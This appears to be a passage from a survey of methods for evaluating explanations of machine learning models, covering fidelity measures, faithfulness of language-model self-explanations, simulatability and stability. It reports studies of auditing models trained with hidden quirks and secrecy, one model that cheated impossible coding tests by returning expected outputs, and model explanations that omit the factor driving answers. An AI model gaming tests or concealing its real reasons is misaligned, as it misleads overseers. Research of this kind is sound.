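Five tools read or changed the model's internal activity. They included sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features labelled with topics, and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. On the models easiest to investigate, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

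A low score doesn't show that a tool's output was wrong. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. These were a good clue, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. This is another form of the blame problem, since a low score could be the fault of the explanation or of its reader.

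The score also depends on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

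Activation oracles' success at finding quirks varied widely. Their average success was 41.1% on the trained models as a whole, but only 10.8% where the researchers had worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training. It was 16.3% on additional models that had learned the quirk by imitating a trained model's outputs. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to interpret also varied with the quirk and the base model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

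Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a method on models made in many different ways and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) adds that researchers should check whether the training has damaged the model's general abilities or made its outputs unnatural. Otherwise, a method might get credit for detecting the damage.

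### Whether an explanation names what changed the answer

Training can also provide a right answer against which to check models' explanations of themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using known weights, much like the bank's formula, and then asked them what weights they used. Their answers correlated with the true weights, while the original models' answers barely did (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing which weights would be sensible.

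When nobody has set the weights, an evaluator has to find out from the model's behaviour which factors matter. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, illustrate this by asking GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model answered 100 times and explained its answers.

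The next step is to change one factor and keep everything else the same. Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders and asked again:

| | A is a man, B a woman | A is a woman, B a man |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses A | 26% | 70% |
| Model chooses B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations that cite traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cite age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cite gender | 0% | 0% |

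The last step is to check whether the explanations name the factor that changed the answer. Gender shifted the rate of choosing A by 44 percentage points, and no explanation mentioned it. A was chosen 48% of the time on average across the two versions, so the factors that the explanations did cite had little combined effect.

Each explanation looks reasonable by itself. In one, B is better because the job involves problem-solving, and in another, A is better because a 54-year-old has more experience. The language model's fluency makes its explanations more plausible but not more faithful. It can write a sensible justification for either candidate, whereas a heatmap that highlights the grass behind a dog looks odd.

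To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues measure how much each factor changes the distribution of answers and how often the explanations mention it, then calculate the correlation between the two. A question has no fixed list of features, unlike a table of applicants, so they use another language model to list the factors and write the altered questions. If that model misses a factor, the test can't detect that the explanations omit it.

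Each question in a faithfulness test needs to be run more than once, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests that rely on a single run for this reason. On the first nurse question, two runs of GPT-3.5 would disagree about 38% of the time even with the question unchanged. An evaluator who ran each version once could easily mistake such a disagreement for the effect of an edit.

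A version of the test that is easier to run inserts a random word. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text left this open. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors, and its explanation cited the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

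The original score for this test is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. An explanation that repeats the whole question gets a perfect score, just as selecting every feature gives perfect recall. Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation, across inserted words, between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The original score is 60%, and the correlation is 0.5.

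The correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on how many of the random words change an answer, and few do. If only 20 words in 1,000 did, and the explanations still mentioned 60% of the words that mattered and 10% of the rest, the correlation would fall to 0.22. Siegel and colleagues therefore also ask for explanations of different lengths and calculate an area under the curve from the two percentages. For the single length in this example, the area stays at 0.75 when the correlation falls. They tested 75 models, and the larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on every measure.

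Developers can also train models on this kind of test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an edit in its explanation if the edit changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. As with explainers trained on deletion, a different measure is then needed to show that the explanations have improved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines whether gains on one measure carry over to others, and concludes that current measures capture different notions of faithfulness.

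### Predicting answers to new questions

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's answers to new questions from its explanation of an earlier answer. Many explanations give a reason that should apply to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the same model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The reader can be a person, but most recent studies use another language model.

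A good reader could predict many answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead the reader.

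Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one dataset, the first question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease, and the second described another patient who differed in at most two facts. Five language models read the explanations and predicted the tested model's answer to the second question. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

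In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

Positive gains don't prove that the explanations reflect the model's own reasons, since any sensible account of an answer might help a reader. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

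| Model explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were always better than those borrowed from other models, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. They can be correct because different models may use similar reasons. Still, only the remaining 2 to 4 percentage points are clear evidence that it matters which model wrote the explanation.

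Even that advantage may depend on the task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

The choice of new questions affects the result. The reader has to guess what the model has learned if a new question is too different from the original, and hardly needs the explanation if it is too similar. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares several ways of writing the questions, using both people and language models as readers. Explanations are harder to test on tasks with open-ended answers. From the explanation "the summary should include the key event", a reader can predict that a summary of an article about the Olympic opening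 ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded.

### Testing the measures on edited models

These measures need the same kind of check as fidelity scores for heatmaps. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create explanations of known quality by editing the facts a model has learned. They make two versions of a model, one in which the singer Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

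A good measure should therefore score that explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer" when it evaluates the first version. Zaman and Srivastava report the share of such pairs that a measure ranks correctly, which would be 0.5 for random scores.

They tested seven measures on two models. The counterfactual edits measure is the word-insertion test. Simulatability here measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to the same question. CC-SHAP compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation. The last four measures in the table below apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The early answering test cuts the reasoning short, the filler tokens test replaces it with dots, and the adding mistakes test inserts errors into it. The answer should change in all three cases if it depends on the reasoning.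 The paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged.

| Measure | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
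| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure. It was the only one to score above 0.5 in all eight tests (two models on four tasks each), but it was significantly better than chance in only five. Filler tokens had the best score in the table for one model but did much worse than chance on the same task for the other.

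The scores near zero are weaker evidence against the measures than they seem, because the formula counts ties as failures. Counterfactual edits and simulatability give each explanation one of a few possible values, so the two explanations in a pair often tie. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced early answering to a yes-or-no result, its score for Qwen on the fact-checking task fell from 0.752 to 0.030. Measures with so few possible values may still be useful as averages over many explanations, which is how Siegel and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues use them.

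The test also depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was nearly always the case for the fact-checking task, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between capital cities, so the analogy results provide little evidence about the measures.

### Planted and natural behaviours

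Training a behaviour into a model gives evaluators a known answer to check explanations against, but it may also make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues describe models trained to keep a secret word. An activation oracle can often reveal the word because the word is active inside the model even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so nothing in the model's activations stands out in this way.

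CHIVE is a system for studying natural behaviours. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real conversations, and another language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigator model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

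Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes internal activity in words. A language model read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. This held for two underlying models and for predictors from three companies. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

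Evaluators could answer these questions correctly by running the edits, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The tools matter most for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. A tool's failure on the easier questions suggests that it would also fail on these harder ones.

However, AuditBench and CHIVE differ in their tasks as well as in whether the behaviours were planted. An investigator in AuditBench has to discover what a model does, while the predictor in CHIVE already knows this and has to judge what causes it. Tools that list active topics are better suited to discovering behaviours. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from the effect of planting by asking CHIVE's questions about models with planted behaviours. If the tools failed there too, the change of task would account for much of the difference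 in results.

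## Which qualities are measured and why fidelity leads

Nearly all the measures described so far test fidelity. Researchers have proposed fewer ways to measure other qualities, such as whether an explanation is short, stable, quick to compute or useful to its reader. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 measures in their 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups by how they work. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly, three more measure it in part, and twelve measure plausibility. Only two measure consistency (whether the explainer returns the same explanation when it runs again), two measure coverage (whether it returns an explanation for every input) and one measures efficiency.

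The number of publications behind each group gives a slightly different picture:

| What the measures do | Quality | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Compare explanations with a known or annotated answer | fidelity and plausibility | 119 |
| Change features in the order that the explanation ranks them | fidelity | 75 |
| Measure the size of the explanation | brevity | 51 |
| Compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's | fidelity | 34 |
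| Time the explainer | efficiency | 34 |
| Compare the explanations of similar inputs | stability | 19 |

The largest group counts towards two qualities because it covers both planted features and people's annotations. Efficiency has as many publications as surrogate agreement but only one group, because measuring it only requires timing. Fidelity has 18 groups partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

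These are also counts of proposals, so they don't show how widely each measure is used. Dembinsky and colleagues included a publication only if it introduced a measure or a new version of one. They also left out evaluations with human participants, so usefulness to people could not appear in the counts.

### What researchers test in practice

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers evaluated their method only with examples, typically a few explanations that looked reasonable. About 58% reported a quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested their explanations with people. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, recruited experts in the relevant field. The share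 relying on examples alone fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

Fidelity's lead is less clear in these papers. They most often measured coherence, which is Nauta and colleagues' name for plausibility, and output-completeness, which is how much of the model's output the explanation accounts for. Correctness, their name for faithfulness to the model, came next. In Nauta and colleagues' wider set of 361 papers, about 60 compared explanations with what people expected to see, and about 30 removed or added features in order of importance. But output-completeness includes surrogate agreement and tests that keep or delete the selected features, all of which Dembinsky and colleagues classify as fidelity. By that broader definition, fidelity would probably come first in practice too.

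*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for tests with people. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI that the researchers found in Scopus, a database of publications, only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The researchers read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

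This calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers ran such a test, and the search was too narrow to establish that. It required "human" or "user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. That is still well below Nauta and colleagues' 22%, but Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers proposing new methods at selective conferences, while Suh and colleagues counted almost any paper that mentioned explainable or interpretable AI. The share for the whole field is probably above 0.7%, though nobody has measured it well.

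Their findings about the papers they did read are more reliable. Of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested human testing, 109 had not tested their explanations with people. Among the 128 that had, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many simply asked people whether the explanation was explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

Many people who use explainers don't evaluate them at all. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers that applied a model to a practical problem, used an explainer and called the model explainable. Of these, 152 (81%) included no evaluation of the explainer. Of the 102 papers that simply used the SHAP software, 92 included no evaluation.

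### Reasons for fidelity's lead

The main argument of principle for putting fidelity first is that the other qualities are of little use without it. An explainer that returned the same sentence for every loan applicant would be perfectly stable, brief and fast, but it would reveal nothing about why the model refused any of them. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore rank fidelity first, followed by stability, then brevity and plausibility, and treat coverage and efficiency as a bonus.

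Fidelity tests also have a practical advantage because they need no participants. Nauta and colleagues collect several reasons why this matters. Small changes to an explainer's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. Online platforms that supply participants often pay them badly, and the results of user studies are hard to replicate. These are good reasons to use automatic measures, but they apply equally to brevity and running time, which take even less effort to measure. Another reason favours fidelity in particular. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so an explainer that accurately describes a strange model may score badly in a user study.

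A fidelity score also lets researchers compare methods, which they need to do because a paper that proposes a new explainer has to show an improvement on the old ones. Brevity can be scored too, but any explainer can win on it by naming a single feature. A fidelity score is less decisive than it looks. The ranking may change with the baseline value or the measure, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that few measures have a threshold for a good explanation. If one explainer scores 0.6 and another 0.5, the first may be better, but a bank still doesn't know whether it is good enough to use.

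The last reason concerns who does the research. Stefanowski writes that current explanation methods reflect the perspective of system developers too much and that of other users too little. A developer wants to know what the network is doing in order to fix it, and has access to the network but not to the patients or loan applicants. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Suh and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 23 workshop papers on explainable AI, only one of which had built its model on social science research. The sample is small, and the survey doesn't show why researchers chose their measures. Developers' needs are also probably not the whole explanation, since the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review measured plausibility more often than correctness.

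### Whether fidelity is enough

The precondition argument is convincing for anyone who wants to learn about the model. An auditor looking for discrimination can't use an explanation that misdescribes the model, however clear it is.

But the argument only justifies testing fidelity first, not testing fidelity alone. If nothing else mattered, the best explanation of a network would be a complete list of its weights, which describes the network perfectly but is impossible to understand. Subhash and colleagues point out that faithfulness and brevity are often in tension, and that the right balance depends on the reader. Someone who wants to reduce their risk of heart disease or qualify for a loan needs a fairly short list on which every item works. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may prefer a long list with some false leads, because they can rule those out themselves but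 could miss a discovery if something were left out.

Suppose a bank's model takes 40 points off an applicant's score: 22 for high credit use, 12 for late payments and 6 for a dozen minor features, including the applicant's postcode. A list of all the deductions has a fidelity score of 1, and a list of only the first two has 0.85. The shorter list is probably better for the applicant, who can quickly see what to work on. An auditor needs the complete list because the shorter one omits the postcode. The fidelity score ranks the complete list first for both readers.

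Such a simplification leaves things out but states nothing false, provided the bank presents the two items as the main reasons and not the only ones. But if the bank replaced "late payments" with "low income" because applicants find income easier to understand, the explanation would mislead everyone. Precision and recall can separate these two kinds of error. The applicant needs high precision, so that every listed reason is real, while the auditor and the scientist need high recall, so that the list includes everything important.

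An unfaithful explanation can occasionally help people. A heatmap that highlights a tumour may help a doctor find it even if the network relied on a label printed by the scanner. But the doctor learns nothing true about the network, and may trust it too much with the next patient. Fidelity is therefore necessary for any benefit that depends on knowing how the model works, but only tests with people can show whether they get that benefit.

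### Explainers built to optimise the score

Some explainers are designed to do well on the measures that researchers later use to judge them. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this makes the evaluation circular and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe the minimal changes that would have led to an applicant's approval, are a common case. Stefanowski notes that many methods for generating them minimise a formula that includes criteria such as the size of the changes. Papers that introduce new methods generally report better results than older methods on selected criteria. When these are the criteria in the formula, better results show that the optimisation worked, but the suggested changes may still be unrealistic. For example, a method that minimises only the size of the change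 could suggest lowering an applicant's age by two years, which is impossible.

Optimising a score can be reasonable. A surrogate is meant to reproduce the model's outputs, so it makes sense to train it to do that. But optimisation also exploits the score's faults. Suppose a deletion test paints pixels black, and scattered black dots confuse the network whatever they cover. An explainer trained to make the output fall as quickly as possible could learn to choose the pixels where dots do the most damage instead of those the network relied on. Its deletion score would improve while its fidelity fell. Testing it on new photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the dots would confuse the network there too.

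A milder form of circularity occurs when researchers try several settings for their explainer, keep the one with the best fidelity score and report that score as evidence.

A second measure is a good check only if its faults differ from those of the first. For an explainer trained on deletion, a good check could be a test with planted features or a network that provably ignores part of its input. Deletion with a different baseline is a weaker check because it shares many of the same faults. This issue may become more pressing, since Nauta and colleagues see the greatest promise in building measures of explanation quality into the training of models. Doing so could improve explanations, but it would leave fewer measures for checking the result.

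### Differences between groups of people

Few researchers have checked whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Dai and colleagues did so on three datasets, about credit, students' performance and criminal defendants. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset and applied six explainers. They compared the quality of explanations between the sexes in the first two datasets and between racial groups in the third, using five random splits of the data.

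| Measure | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Fidelity: prediction gap | 11 of 36 (30.6%) |
| Fidelity: agreement with the regression's weights | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
| Number of important features | 11 of 36 (30.6%) |
| Stability under small changes | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| Consistency between runs | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |

Of the 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about eight. Twenty of the 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset differed on at least one measure. Integrated Gradients had significant differences in 33% of its comparisons, SHAP in 30% and LIME in 11%.

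The five splits reuse the same records, so a significant result shows that a gap is consistent within one dataset, and the gap might not appear in new data. The gap may also come from the model rather than the explainer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a model may really use more features for one group, in which case the explanations for that group should be longer. Similarly, if the model's output is more sensitive to added noise for women, their prediction gap will tend to be larger even if the explanations are equally good. An evaluator can test for this by scoring random explanations for each group. If those scores differ between groups as much as the scores of the real explanations do, the model is probably the cause.

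*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) found differences far more often in language models. The researchers applied six explainers to five models, including BERT and GPT-2. Most of their data were pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Explanation quality differed significantly between the genders in 72.4% of 5,040 results. In 54.8% of the results, the difference was both significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers call considerable, though 0.2 is small by the usual convention. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of exactly 0.2 means that a random explanation for the better-served gender is better than a random one for the other gender about 56% of the time.

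The differences remained when the researchers trained two models from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences, and they concluded that the explainers contribute to the problem. However, the models' task was to identify the gender in each sentence, so the two genders were also the two output classes. As Faber and colleagues pointed out for graph networks, a model may detect evidence for only one class and output the other by default. The explanations for the two classes could then differ in quality without any fault in the explainer. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the direction of the fidelity gaps seemed to depend more on the model than on the explainer, which fits this alternative.

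The results on COMPAS avoid this problem because the models predicted reoffending. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed significantly between men and women in 63% of runs. The figure was below 40% for soft versions of the two measures, which partly mask each word according to its importance instead of deleting it. But the men and women in COMPAS also differ in other ways, such as their number of previous offences, so gender may not explain the whole gap.

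Dhaini and colleagues knew of only three earlier studies of such disparities, all on tabular data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues found that balancing the number of people from each group and using robust training methods could narrow the fidelity gap.

### Uncertainty, action and manipulation

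Researchers seldom measure an explanation's own uncertainty. Suppose LIME gives income a weight of 40. A user can put some trust in that number if new random samples give weights between 38 and 42, but not if they give weights from 5 to 75. An explainer could report this range, and an evaluator could check whether 90% confidence ranges contain the right value 90% of the time. Nauta and colleagues list only two papers that measured the accuracy of confidence estimates in explanations. They also mention one argument against showing such estimates, that people find probabilities hard to judge. Evaluators could still use the ranges to tell whether two explainers really differ. However, a narrow range shows only that sampling noise is low, and the weight can still be wrong if the explainer uses an unsuitable baseline.

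A faithful explanation may also be impossible to act on. If a model rejects an applicant because their credit history is too short, the applicant can only wait. Dembinsky and colleagues found seven publications with measures of actionability, and Nauta and colleagues list two papers that measured how costly or difficult a suggested change would be. These measures need information that the model doesn't contain, such as which features nobody can change (age, for example) and whether a particular applicant could save another 2,000 this year.

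Resistance to manipulation has received a little more attention, with ten publications on altered inputs and four on altered models in Dembinsky and colleagues' review. Typically, someone makes a change that alters the explanation but leaves the model's outputs nearly the same. This matters most when the model's owner benefits from a favourable explanation, such as a lender trying to convince a regulator that it ignores race. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built openly discriminatory models whose behaviour LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. A good fidelity score on other models does not protect against this, so a regulator should test the lender's model directly instead of relying on the lender's explanations.

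## Measuring stability

An explanation can change for three reasons. The input may differ slightly, as when a loan officer enters an income of 30,100 instead of 30,000. The explainer may draw different random numbers when run again on the same application. Or someone may change one of the explainer's settings, such as the baseline value. Evaluators should measure the effects of these changes separately. A model may treat two similar applications differently, which would justify different explanations, whereas a second run explains the same model and input. Many papers use the term "robustness" for stability, or measure its opposite, sensitivity.

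### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

ratio = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ near x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. A low ratio means the explanation is stable. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the evaluator chooses x′ from real test inputs close to x.

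In one example, two photographs of a bull mastiff looked identical and the network gave that label nearly the same probability for both (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the plain gradient's heatmaps were very different. Explainers that query the model with perturbed inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods. LIME's randomness probably contributed. If two runs on the same input produce explanations that differ by 0.1, then for two inputs 0.001 apart, randomness alone can make the ratio of explanation difference to input distance about 100. Using the same random seed for both inputs removes much of this effect.

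*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced maximum sensitivity alongside infidelity. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation for any input within a distance r of x. Unlike the Lipschitz ratio, it does not divide the change by the distance between the inputs, so it can never exceed the Lipschitz ratio times r. Average sensitivity uses the mean change, so that one unusual point does not determine the result.

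Evaluators usually estimate these measures from random samples. *SAFARI* (Huang, 2023) uses search algorithms instead because serious failures are rare. If one altered input in 10,000 gets a very different explanation, 100 random samples have about a 1% chance of including such an input.

### When a correct explanation has to change

Suppose a lender rates an applicant's income (x₁) and savings (x₂) from 0 to 1, and a model returns the lower rating, f = min(x₁, x₂). The model's output depends only on whichever rating is lower. The applicants (0.49, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.50) are 0.02 apart, but their correct gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distance between these gradients is √2, or about 1.41, so the Lipschitz ratio is 1.41/0.02, or about 71.

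The table compares the gradient with two smoother explanations and a constant one. The last column is the fall in output that each explanation predicts if the first applicant's x₁ drops by 0.01. The actual fall is 0.0100.

| Explanation | First applicant | Second applicant | Ratio | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 71 | 0.0100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 37 | 0.0076 |
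| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 4 | 0.0053 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.0050 |

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation gets a perfect score on every measure of this kind.

Dai and colleagues argue that when similar inputs get different explanations, the explanations can't all be credibly correct. In this example, however, both gradients are correct, even though the model's outputs differ by only 0.01. Instability is therefore evidence against an explainer only if the model responds similarly to small changes in both inputs, which similar outputs don't establish. An evaluator can check this by making the same small change to both inputs. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the first applicant's output by 0.01 but doesn't change the second applicant's, so the explanations should differ.

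The bull mastiff is a similar case. A program computes the plain gradient exactly, so if the gradients differ between the two photographs, the network's slopes differ too. The heatmap correctly describes those slopes but is a poor guide to which pixels matter in photographs like these.

Smoothing can also improve fidelity, depending on the size of the changes the explanation should predict. Lowering the first applicant's ratings by 0.1, one at a time, reduces the output by 0.10 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. The gradient predicts 0.10 and 0, which gives an infidelity of 0.0041. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 predicts 0.053 and 0.047, which halves the infidelity to 0.0020. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. Unlike the constant explanation, SmoothGrad still depends on the model. For an applicant with ratings of 0.2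 and 0.8, it correctly returns (1, 0).

Stability and fidelity also conflict in experiments. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* found that, on transparent models, LIME was the least stable of three explainers but came closest to the reference explanations. Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping fidelity above a minimum level.

A model can cause only limited instability in exact Shapley values. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, its Shapley values change by at most 2√d × L times that distance, where d is the number of features. For the lender's model, L is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is 2.8. With a baseline of 0, the actual ratio of the change in Shapley values to the distance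 between inputs is 0.35, because the Shapley values always divide the output equally between the two ratings. If KernelSHAP exceeded the limit, the cause would be sampling error.

### Allowing for changes in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does. They propose three relative stability measures. Each starts with the percentage change in every attribution and combines these into one number, which the evaluator divides by a measure of how much something else changed:

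| Measure | Divides by |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | the percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | the percentage change in the activity of the network's hidden neurons |
| Relative output stability | the change in the model's raw output score |

Relative measures of stability divide the percentage change in an explanation by the change in the model's neurons or output, so a large change in the explanation raises the score less if the neurons or output also changed a lot. The score is the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and lower is better. Using percentages also makes it possible to compare explainers whose attributions have different scales, whereas doubling every attribution doubles both the Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity. When Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers this way on three tabular datasets,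 SmoothGrad was the most stable.

The correction only partly works. The lender's model switches features while its output moves by 0.01, so relative output stability still penalises the correct gradient. The switch is more likely to show in the activity of hidden neurons, but that activity can also change while the model keeps using the same features. A constant explanation still scores a perfect 0. Using percentages also means that a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40, and that a change from exactly 0 requires division by zero.

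Nor can the correction do much to change which explainer wins. For any given pair of inputs, the change in the model is the same for every explainer, so dividing by it leaves their order unchanged. The order can change only because different measures may pick different nearby inputs as the worst case. Rankings from the benchmark *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) fit this argument (1 is the most stable):

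| Explainer | Lipschitz ratio | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient×Input | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The three relative measures agree almost perfectly with one another, so their disagreement with the older measures must come mainly from expressing changes as percentages. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input probably fall so far because they multiply by pixel values or by differences from a baseline, which leaves many attributions near zero, where a small change is a large percentage.

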